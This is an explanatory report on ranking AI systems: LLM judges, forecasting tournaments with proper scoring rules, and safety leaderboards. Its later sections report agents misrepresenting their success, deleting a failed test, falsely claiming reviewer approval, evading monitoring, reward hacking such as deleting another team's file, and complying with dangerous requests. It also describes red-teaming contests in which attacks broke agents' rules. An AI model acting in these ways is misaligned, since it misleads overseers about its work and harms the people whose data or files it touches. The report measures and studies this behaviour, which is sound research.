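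Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that the judge's own answers often deserved to win, but that a harmful preference remained when the judge's own answer was wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and Nguyen (2026) found that much of the unjustified self-preference they measured disappeared when they used a better standard of comparison, regardless of the judge's size or accuracy. Arena's 70 percent is therefore best read as a measure of disagreement between judges and voters, only part of which may be bias.

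The choice of judge can greatly change a model's score. Kargi and Salinas report that Gemini 2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard was 79.0 percent with one judge and 49.1 percent with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The difference equals about 236 rating points. Self-preference may explain part of it, since Gemini 2.5 is one of the benchmark's standard judges. The stated margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 percentage points, and they covered chance variation between prompts but not the effect of changing the judge.

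Using a panel of judges, as GDPval-AA now does, reduces the advantage of models related to any one judge. If four judges came from different developers and each had the 60 percent bias above, a model related to one judge would win 52.5 percent of its comparisons with equally good models unrelated to any judge. Equally good models from the four developers would be even with one another, but models from other developers would still be at a slight disadvantage.

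### How closely AI-judged ratings match human ones

In 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard, compared three AI-judged benchmarks with human votes on 20 leading models.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Agreement allowing for confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| MT-bench | 91.3% | 26.1% |

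MT-bench ordered the models about as well as AlpacaEval, but it was too imprecise to separate most of them with confidence. The benchmarks also used different prompts, so these differences don't show which judging method was best.

AI judges can rank models in the right order and still misjudge the gaps between them. Kargi and Salinas had eight AI judges each assess about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 Arena models, then compared the resulting ratings with those from human votes. When they counted each verdict as a win, loss or tie, the judges' ratings were off by an average of 45.9 points. All eight judges tended to rate strong models too high and weak models too low. People would therefore choose the favorite less often than these ratings predict, which is the reverse of the favorite-longshot bias.

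The error arises because a win-or-loss verdict does not record how close the comparison was. The judges scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the average difference was typically 0.61 points between two top models and 1.54 between a top model and a weak one, yet both count as a full win. A judge that consistently notices small advantages will choose the better model more often than people do, because people's tastes vary.

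Kargi and Salinas corrected this by converting the average score difference s into a probability,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs)),

and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these probabilities. They chose β to match human votes on other models. For the judge Qwen3.5 27B, β was 0.60, so a one-point lead counted as a 65 percent chance of winning and a four-point lead as 92 percent. The average error across the eight judges fell to 17.9 points, while the order of the models barely changed. This is a form of shrinkage, but human votes determine how much to apply.

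Lushtaku and colleagues used a similar conversion but got an average error of 54 points. They had only about 2,000 comparisons, fewer than Kargi and Salinas, and fixed the conversion at β = 0.3 in advance. Their 20 models were also stronger than those in Kargi and Salinas's main test. Kargi and Salinas found that their method sometimes failed for Qwen judges when they applied it to other sets of votes, so 17.9 points may be too optimistic for new models.

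The models in the pool also affect how good a judge appears to be. Suppose a judge's rating errors have a standard deviation of 22 points, roughly what an average error of 17.9 implies. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true ones is about 0.98. If the models are closer, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same judge's correlation is about 0.67. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku and colleagues used the 20 models with the most votes. The rank correlations for general-purpose judges were only 0.67 to 0.78, with very wide margins of error.

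### Close races at the top

Average errors of 18 or 54 points are small compared with the hundreds of points between strong and weak models, but large compared with the gaps between the leaders. The table shows how often an AI judge would put two models in the right order if its errors for the two models were independent and followed a bell curve.

| True gap | Average error of 17.9 points | Average error of 54 points |
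|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 56% | 52% |
| 11 points | 64% | 55% |
| 50 points | 94% | 70% |
| 100 points | 99.9% | 85% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were 11 points apart on November 24, 2026. An AI judge with an average error of 54 points would do little better than chance at choosing between them. It might do better if its errors were similar for both models, as they could be for two models from the same developer, because shared errors cancel.

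Kargi and Salinas also calculated intervals meant to contain a new model's human rating 90 percent of the time. They measured how far the judges' ratings were from the human ratings of models that already had them, and set the width to cover 90 percent of those errors. Even with the corrected ratings, the typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge. The 90 percent rate is guaranteed only if new models resemble the old ones, and it is an average across models, so a particular developer's models could fall outside their intervals more often.

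Arena's AutoEval did much better. Arena trained it on votes cast through April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its rank correlation with human votes was above 0.98, and it always chose the better of two models when they were more than 15 points apart. But AutoEval learned from Arena's own voters, so this accuracy may not carry over to other users. Arena also found that human votes can't reliably separate models within 5 points of each other. At 5 points, people are expected to prefer the higher-rated model only 50.7 percent of the time.

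## Forecasting contests between AI systems

In a forecasting contest, AI systems give probabilities for future events, such as an election or a company's quarterly sales, and are scored on what happens rather than on the choices of voters or AI judges. This makes forecasting contests the form of AI evaluation closest to a betting pool.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, describes a simple rule that is not proper, in which the score is the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, someone who knows that a fair die has a 17 percent chance of landing on six will average 0.72 by reporting 17 percent, but 0.80 by reporting 5 percent.

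The Brier score, which dates from 1950, avoids this problem by using the squared error. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster reports y, the average penalty is

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)².

Only (y − p)² depends on the report, and it is zero only when y = p.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Its average, p ln y + (1 − p) ln(1 − y), is also highest at y = p, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 99 to 99.9 percent gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the same change loses only about 0.02 if the event doesn't happen.

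### The peer score

Metaculus ranks forecasters in its tournaments by a relative version of the logarithmic score:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others).

Suppose three people forecast the same event.

| Forecast | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +37.9 | −80.5 |
| 60% | −5.3 | +23.5 |
| 50% | −32.6 | +57.0 |

The peer scores in each column add up to zero, so one forecaster's gain is the others' loss. Honest reporting still maximizes a forecaster's expected peer score, just as it maximizes the expected log score. A forecaster's report can't change the others' log scores, so subtracting their average shifts the expected score by the same amount for every possible report.

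With n forecasters, a forecaster's peer score is n/(n − 1) times the difference between its own score and the average score of the whole field. This is almost the same calculation as Agent Arena's original net improvement, so a strong newcomer also lowers everyone else's peer score.

A new entrant can reverse the order of two forecasters only if they answer different questions, because Metaculus adds up the scores and gives zero for a skipped question. Suppose A averages +5 on 100 questions and B averages +12 on 50, so B leads by 600 to 500. If weak entrants then join and raise each of their peer scores by 4 points, A leads by 900 to 800.

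### Why prizes for rank reward exaggeration

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 60 percent chance of happening. The best score wins the only prize, and a random draw breaks ties. If all ten report 60 percent, each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one of them reports 100 percent instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, so its chance of winning rises to 60 percent. When the event doesn't happen, it makes no difference how badly that forecaster scores, because every place below first wins nothing.

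Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward zero or one. Racetrack odds with a favorite-longshot bias have the opposite error of being too close to even.

If all ten forecasters think strategically, the contest can turn into a pari-mutuel pool. Suppose six report 100 percent and four report zero. The six share a 60 percent chance of the prize and the four share a 40 percent chance, so each again has one chance in ten. No forecaster can do better by switching sides or reporting something in between. None of them reports its true belief, but the ten forecasts still average 60 percent.

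*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Andrew Landgraf won its 2017 contest to predict college basketball games by modeling both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Large exaggerations help a contestant less when there are more questions. The table covers contests in which every question is independent and has a 60 percent chance of "yes", nine contestants always report 60 percent, and the lowest total Brier score wins.

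| Questions | Chance of winning if the tenth reports 60% | If the tenth reports 70% | If the tenth reports 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 38% | 6% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | Almost 0% |
| 300 | 10% | 3% | Almost 0% |

After 300 questions, a system can still gain an advantage by exaggerating slightly. If it reported 61 percent instead of 60, it would win 43 percent of the time, because the change would break its tie with identical rivals. But a one-point error hardly matters to anyone using the forecasts.

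The table also applies to a contestant who is naturally overconfident and isn't trying to game the contest. That contestant will often win a short contest with a prize for first place, even though the other nine forecast better.

### Payment rules that keep forecasts honest

An organizer who can divide the money could keep forecasters honest by paying them in proportion to their peer scores. This would work because the peer score has the same form as the payment in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), where each forecaster receives a proper score minus the average score of the others. However, forecasters with negative scores would have to pay in.

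Lambert and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extended the idea to forecasters who stake different amounts:

payout = stake × (1 + own score − average score, weighted by stakes).

Suppose A stakes $60 on a forecast of 80 percent and B stakes $40 on a forecast of 50 percent, and each forecast scores 1 minus its squared error. If the event happens, A receives $65.04 and B $34.96. If it doesn't, A receives $50.64 and B $49.36. The payouts always add up to the $100 staked, as in a pari-mutuel pool without a fee. A bettor in an ordinary pool can only choose a side, while A's payout depends on the exact probability it reports. A's average payout is highest if it reports the probability it believes.

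Dividing the pool in proportion to the scores themselves encourages dishonesty, though it seems simpler. Suppose A and B both believe that an event has an 80 percent chance, and B reports 80 percent. A gets half of the pool by reporting the same, but can expect 50.7 percent of it by reporting 70 percent. When the unlikely outcome occurs, both scores are low, so each point is worth a larger share. Witkowski and colleagues note that this pushes forecasts toward less likely outcomes, the same direction as the favorite-longshot bias.

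If there is only one prize, the organizer has to use chance. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no rule without a random element can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Their solution is a lottery in which forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where scores run from 0 to 1. In the example with ten forecasters, reporting 100 percent instead of 60 now lowers the chance of winning from 10 percent to 8.4.

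The lottery's drawback is that even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning, or 20 percent in a field of ten. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Forecasters have a strict incentive to report honestly in this version if they also believe the questions are independent.

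The lottery method may need an impractical number of questions, however. Suppose one of ten forecasters has an average Brier score 0.02 better than each of the others. Over 300 questions, this forecaster would win 30.6 lotteries on average and each rival 29.9, while luck typically moves each total by about 5. The best forecaster would therefore win the prize only slightly more often than if the winner were drawn at random. Adding up the scores identifies the best forecaster with far fewer questions, but it again rewards forecasters for exaggerating.

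### Metaculus' AI tournaments

Metaculus runs a tournament for AI forecasting bots every four months, with $50,000 in prizes. Each bot's share of the money is proportional to the square of its total peer score, and bots with a negative total get nothing. Metaculus describes this payout rule as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

The arithmetic mostly supports that description. Squaring rewards risk, because good luck raises a squared total by more than equally bad luck lowers it. Suppose a bot believes an event has a 60 percent chance, and all its rivals report 60 percent. Reporting 70 percent would lower the bot's peer score by 2.3 points on average. The added risk would make up for this only if the bot expected fewer than about 105 points in total from the other questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, which had 297 scored questions, the tenth-placed bot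 had 3,750 points.

Weak bots have more reason to gamble, since a total of −500 pays the same as zero. Metaculus also doesn't pay prizes below $50, which could give a bot just under that limit a reason to take risks. For strong bots, the formula encourages risk-taking far less than a single prize would. The spring winner's total was 1.45 times the tenth-place bot's, which would earn it 2.1 times as much.

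Metaculus also compares the bots with its Pros, a selected group of human forecasters. It combines the forecasts of ten bots, usually by taking the median, and does the same for ten Pros. The difference between the two teams' log scores doesn't depend on how many other bots entered. In spring, Metaculus chose the bot team by results on questions that the Pros didn't answer, then compared the teams on 99 others. This avoided selection bias, because luck on the first set of questions gave a bot no advantage on the second.

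*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average difference per question for every season with a comparison. A negative number means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

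On yes-or-no questions, a difference of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82 percent as much probability as the Pros did, and a difference of −0.26 means 99.7 percent as much. The bots have therefore nearly closed the gap, and neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant.

The spring result would have looked different if Metaculus had counted wins, as HELM once did. The Pros outscored the bots on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The result also depends on which bots are included. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

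Individual rankings are less reliable because luck affects them more. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The number of questions answered also affects the order. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-best average among Pros and bots, but it ranked 15th by total score because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

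Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* ranks language models that all use the same simple prompt. Their scores come from head-to-head comparisons, with GPT-4o set to zero. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the models with a score of 15.92, still below both human baselines. The bots that nearly match the Pros are more elaborate and typically search for news and combine several forecasts.

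Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was leading the summer Cup on August 20 and that AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compared such results to exhibition matches. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) said that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people. So far, the team comparisons support only the claim that they are equal.

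### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, a term that originally meant the top 2 percent of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project tournament. Half of the overall score comes from questions on prediction markets and similar platforms, and half from questions generated from databases, such as questions about share prices.

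The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while AI systems answer new ones every two weeks. ForecastBench therefore adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Suppose forecaster A has an average squared error of 0.18 on questions where the market's was 0.20, and forecaster B has an average of 0.06 on questions where the market's was 0.05. B's raw score is much better, but A ranks higher after the adjustment because only A beat the market.

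Where it doesn't use a market price, ForecastBench jointly estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty from all the scores. This method links forecasters through shared questions, much as the Bradley–Terry model links chess players through shared opponents. Epoch AI explains that the final scale runs from 0 to 100 percent, and an uninformed guess scores 50 percent.

The adjustment makes the scores partly relative. If markets become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems trade on them, the questions will look easier. If the market's squared error fell from 0.10 to 0.08, a system whose error stayed at 0.08 would go from beating the market by 0.02 to matching it. The comparison with the superforecasters of 2024 would then understate how well current AI systems forecast.

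In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. The p-value for its overall difference from the superforecasters was 0.41, and those for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values don't prove equality, because a test with too few questions can miss a real gap.

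Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has raised two objections. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the people and the AI systems answered entirely different questions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected some system to beat the human score by chance, given enough attempts. If 30 systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of beating it, there would be a 79 percent chance that at least one did. Systems that answer the same questions tend to do well or badly together, so the real figure would be lower.

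Chance is a less convincing explanation when many systems do well. On the benchmark's early leaderboard, which covers only database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The objection about different questions is stronger, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

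### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena scores AI systems on events from prediction markets. Besides the Brier score and a measure of calibration, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduces an average return, which is what a system would have earned by spending one dollar in each market on the contract its forecast favored. If "yes" costs 60 cents and the system gives the event more than a 60 percent chance, the dollar buys 1.67 "yes" contracts, which return $1.67 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

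Exaggeration does not affect this measure in such a case, because forecasts of 61 and 99 percent lead to the same purchase. The measure is also very noisy. A $1 bet on a winning contract priced at 2 cents returns $50, which alone adds 50 cents to the average over 100 markets.

The average return also depends on errors in the market prices. If a market overprices longshots, as Kalshi has, a system that knows nothing about the events could beat the average bettor. It could copy the prices and move each one slightly toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so that it always buys the favorite.

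### Evidence of exaggeration by AI entrants

Neither Metaculus' tournament results nor its survey of bot makers shows AI entrants exaggerating their forecasts to win. The closest evidence comes from a survey question about extremizing, which means using code to push forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent. Among 41 bots in the spring 2026 tournament, those that extremized tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30. This could easily be due to chance, since Metaculus tested 33 features.

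An average of several forecasts is often too cautious, and some respected methods correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the average away from 50 percent. A system that extremizes is therefore not necessarily trying to game the contest.

Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* also limits one way of gaming the contest by allowing each user only one bot that can win prizes. A user with two could have one forecast 100 percent and the other zero on the same uncertain questions, then collect a prize for whichever got lucky.

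Exaggeration would be hard to recognize from the forecasts alone. It can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, as Lichtendahl and Winkler noted, but language models may be overconfident even without a prize. Metaculus could look for exaggeration by comparing prize-seeking bots with its own bots, which can't win money. If both used the same language model, but events given a 90 percent chance by the prize-seeking bots happened less often than those given the same chance by Metaculus's bots, the prize might be the reason. Differences in how developers built the bots could have the same effect.

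## Safety rankings of models

A safety ranking depends on what its makers count as a failure, because no event settles whether a model is safe the way events settle who was right in a forecasting contest. Some safety rankings only compare models with one another, while others publish how often each model fails. Chatbot Arena isn't a safety ranking, but its voters can reward a model for answering requests it should refuse.

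### Refusals in preference votes

A model can refuse a request by citing possible harm (an ethical refusal) or something it can't do, such as checking today's weather (a technical refusal). Stefan Pasch compared the two in a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena votes, cited in *RAW* (2026), a paper on measuring aversion to refusals. Ethical refusals won less often than either technical refusals or ordinary answers. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, for instance if it involved something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. In related work, Pasch found that AI judges rated ethical refusals more favorably than people did.

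Even rare refusals can change a ranking. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A refuses 4 percent of prompts and B answers them all. If A wins 10 percent of the votes on the prompts it refuses, its score against B is 0.96 × 50 + 0.04 × 10, or 48.4 percent. That puts A 11 points behind on the Elo scale, as much as the gap between the top two models on Chatbot Arena in late November 2026. If AI judges voted instead and preferred the refusal 30 percent of the time, A would be only about 6 points behind.

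A would be level with B if B refused the same prompts. A developer can gain 11 points on every rival that still refuses by making its model more permissive, and the rivals can regain those points by doing the same. If they all do, the ratings return to where they started, but every model now answers the requests.

The voter is also the person who made the request, so if someone asks for help with a scam, the intended victim doesn't get a vote. Voters may not think much about the victim either. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the way a model responded explained about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought the response was, while the user's intent explained 0.04 percent. Direct refusals drew the most negative reactions. Reactions to partial compliance, in which the model gives some of the requested help, were closest to those for a full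 answer. A developer could therefore lose fewer votes by changing how its model declines, without making it answer more harmful requests in full.

Some refusals deserve to lose. A model that refuses to write a convincing threat for a crime writer's villain, for example, is less useful without being safer. But a vote can't separate deserved losses from undeserved ones. Suppose model C refuses two prompts in every 100, both dangerous, and model D also refuses two, both harmless. If voters dislike all refusals equally, C and D lose the same number of points, although only C's refusals were justified. Pasch's finding that the penalty is smaller for sensitive requests suggests that voters make some distinction, but they still penalize justified refusals.

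A test that includes both harmful and harmless requests can directly distinguish models that refuse selectively from models that refuse indiscriminately. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when users try to get around their refusals. If the two abilities counted equally, a model that refused everything would score 50 percent, the same as one that refused nothing.

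### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on October 8, 2026, scores models using records of agents at work instead of votes between two answers. It covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena looks for failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. In its examples, agents deleted files without permission and claimed to have done checks that they never performed. Arena reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and that newer generations of models did better than older ones.

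The index is probably a relative score, because Arena has scored agents relative to other models. Its agent leaderboard launched with a score called net improvement, which measures how far a model is from the average model. Since November, Arena has anchored its agent scores to a set of established models. A relative score does not show how often an agent causes failures such as deleting a file, even though those failures do not depend on what other agents do.

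A relative score can still support Arena's finding that newer models are better aligned, as long as old and new models are in the same comparison, but it can't show how much safer models have become. Reducing the failure rate from 40 to 30 percent and reducing it from 11 to 1 percent are both 10-point improvements, but the first removes a quarter of the failures and the second more than nine-tenths.

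*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, gives absolute rates of misbehavior in real work. Of 8,600 coding sessions, about 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. Other agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

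These rates count only severe cases, so a broader definition would give higher ones, but teams can still use them to plan. A team that runs 50 coding sessions a week could expect about one seriously misleading report of success each week. At half that rate, it would still get one about every two weeks. These rates do not depend on how the agent ranks against others.

### Arena's agent safety leaderboard

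Arena published a second safety ranking on December 3, 2026, this time with absolute rates. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Arena selected 735 dangerous requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each of fifteen open-weight models received every request five times in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access or real accounts. Other AI models then judged whether the agent had actually helped.

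| Result | Share of runs with compliance |
|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (best) | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (second) | 8.4% |
| Average of 15 models | About 15% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (worst) | 44.2% |

Each model was run five times on each of 735 dangerous requests, for a total of 3,675 runs. Inkling 2 Small complied in about 132 runs, so it helped with roughly 27 to 132 different requests. Its first-place ranking means that it was safer than 14 other models, not that it reliably refused.

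Repeated attempts raise the risk that a model will comply. On average, models complied at least once in five tries on 28.8 percent of requests, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so on 68.3 percent. If each of its runs had an independent 44.2 percent chance of compliance, its figure would have been 1 − 0.558⁵, or about 95 percent. The difference shows that its behavior depends heavily on the request. It refused about 32 percent of the requests all five times and complied with the others in about 65 percent of runs.

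For this model, the single-run rate alone would understate the danger from a persistent user, while treating the tries as independent would exaggerate it. The test only repeated the request, so it leaves out the danger from users who argue with the model or rephrase.

Some of the failures would be hard to see in a chat. In 29.5 percent of cases, a model eventually refused but had already taken some action. A grader who read only the last message would count these as successful refusals. Models complied in 26.9 percent of runs that they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1 percent of runs that they began with a written reply. This difference doesn't prove that making agents write first would prevent compliance, since a model that has already recognized a request as dangerous is probably more likely to begin with a written reply.

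Arena plans to test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way. If five of them do better, Inkling 2 Small will drop from first place to sixth, but its rate will still be 3.6 percent. The rates still depend on the mix of requests. Models complied with 18.9 percent of fraud requests and 11.6 percent of cyberattack requests, so a collection with a larger share of fraud requests would have raised the average model's rate.

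### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and publishes absolute rates for each. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026),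 a Ukrainian news report, gives several of the rates below.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven of 20 places. The cheating rates are far more informative than the places. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 15 times as often as Claude Fable 5.2. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol may be due to chance. Even with 1,000 runs each, they would have cheated 8 and 11 times, and two equally honest models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

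The average over 25 scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 4 percent, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2's rate. A model that cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario would have the same average. The first model would be dangerous for one kind of work and safe for the rest, while nobody could predict when the second would cheat. A buyer would need the rate for each scenario to tell them apart.

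How safe Grok 4.7 appears depends heavily on the test. It was among the highest scorers on Arena's Alignment Index but cheated in 50.9 percent of Gray Swan's runs. Both results can be correct, because Gray Swan's scenarios test for cheating, while many real tasks offer no tempting shortcut. If one real session in 50 offered one and an agent took it half of the time, the agent would cheat in only 1 percent of sessions. Some of that cheating would also go unnoticed, because real tasks aren't set up to catch it. Differences in settings may matter too. Still, someone who saw only Grok's high rank on the Alignment Index would have no reason to expect it to cheat that often on any test.

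A low cheating rate doesn't make a model safe in other respects. Gray Swan also measures how often safeguards fail when someone tries to get help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical safeguards fail | Biological safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are chances of failure within one attempt. If 1,000 people each made one such attempt to get help with biological weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards would fail about 29 times and Gemini 4 Neon's about 62 times. The comparison is useful, but Gemini 4 Neon's higher failure rate doesn't make 29 failures acceptable. These rates don't measure how much harm would follow, because someone who gets past a safeguard may still be unable to build a weapon.

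The cheating rate also needs careful interpretation. Deleting another team's file is a nuisance, and most of the benchmark's tasks are ordinary. InternetUA cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. The rate may therefore be a warning sign of other misbehavior, but it is not a measure of it.

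### Prize rules in red-teaming competitions

In red teaming, people try to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the weakness. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which participants earn money for doing this to AI models. It has held 19 since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. The version it launched in October 2026 offers $300,000 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

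*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 (at least 3.3 percent) made an agent violate its rules, for example by revealing private data. In later tests with some of the best attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 tries.

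A success rate of this kind may not be absolute, even though it is a count of failures per attempt, because participants choose where to spend their time and the prizes affect that choice. An organizer could pay them in several ways.

| Prize rule | Where participants have most reason to work | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward for every success | The easiest models | Weaknesses in harder models go undiscovered |
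| A reward for the first success against each model | Models that nobody has yet broken | The hardest models face the most skilled participants |
| A reward for the number of different models broken | Models the participant hasn't broken yet | Attempts spread more evenly |
| A fixed number of paid attempts per model | Every model equally | Other models have little effect on the number of attempts |

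Under the first rule, adding an unsafe model to the pool can keep a safer model's weaknesses from being found. If the 1.8 million attempts had been spread evenly, each of the 22 agents would have faced about 82,000. Suppose one agent has a weakness, and each attempt has a 1 in 50,000 chance of exposing it. With 82,000 attempts, the chance of exposure is about 80 percent. If a much easier agent then enters and attackers direct three-quarters of those attempts at it instead, the chance falls to about 34 percent. The first agent's developer may conclude that the unchanged agent is secure.

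Dividing successes by attempts corrects for the number of attempts but not for who makes them. Suppose skilled participants succeed in 5 percent of their attempts against a model and beginners in 0.5 percent. If each group makes half of the attempts, the model's failure rate is 2.75 percent. Now suppose a new prize for breaking a different model draws away most of the skilled participants. If those who remain make only 10 percent of the attempts, the rate falls to 0.95 percent, and the first model looks almost three times as robust.

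Participants' skill seems to vary greatly. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of them ever succeeded. They had 157,308 successes, an average of 133 each. If a few hundred of them moved from one model to another, both models' attack success rates could change noticeably.

Gray Swan hides the models' names during competitions, which prevents participants from choosing targets by reputation, but they can still notice which anonymous model is easiest to break. The live leaderboards that the 2025 paper describes may also influence which models participants attack, since someone close to a prize has a reason to look for quick points.

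Testing every model with the same set of attacks removes the effect of participants' choices during the test, but the ranking still depends on which models they chose to attack when they found those attacks. Suppose models X and Y are equally robust, and each attack succeeds 50 percent of the time against the model where it was found and 20 percent of the time against the other. If participants found 80 of the 100 attacks on X and 20 on Y, X will fail 44 percent of the tests and Y 26 percent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks often carry over from one model to another, and the more they do, the smaller this error becomes.

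Gray Swan uses its competitions to collect attacks for its other tests, so some of the tracker's rates could contain the same error. A model that participants rarely attacked in past competitions may be tested with attacks that are less well suited to it. Gray Swan could check for this by separately reporting each model's results against attacks that participants discovered on other models.

The effect of prizes on the published results is unknown. Measuring it would take an experiment, such as assigning some participants to models at random and comparing the failure rates with those from participants who could choose their models. Gray Swan has enough participants for this. Random assignment would make the models' results comparable, as in Agent Arena.

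Red-teaming competitions are still just as useful for finding weaknesses. A prize that draws skilled people to the hardest model is a poor way to compare models, but it may be the best way to find out how that model fails. Developers can fix a weakness even if the competition didn't measure how common it was.

### What a ranking adds to absolute rates

The leaders in three of these measurements still fail. The rates aren't comparable between rows because each test counts something different.

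| Measurement | Leader | Leader's failure rate | Failures per 10,000 | Last-placed model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's agent safety leaderboard | Inkling 2 Small | 3.6% | 360 | 44.2% |
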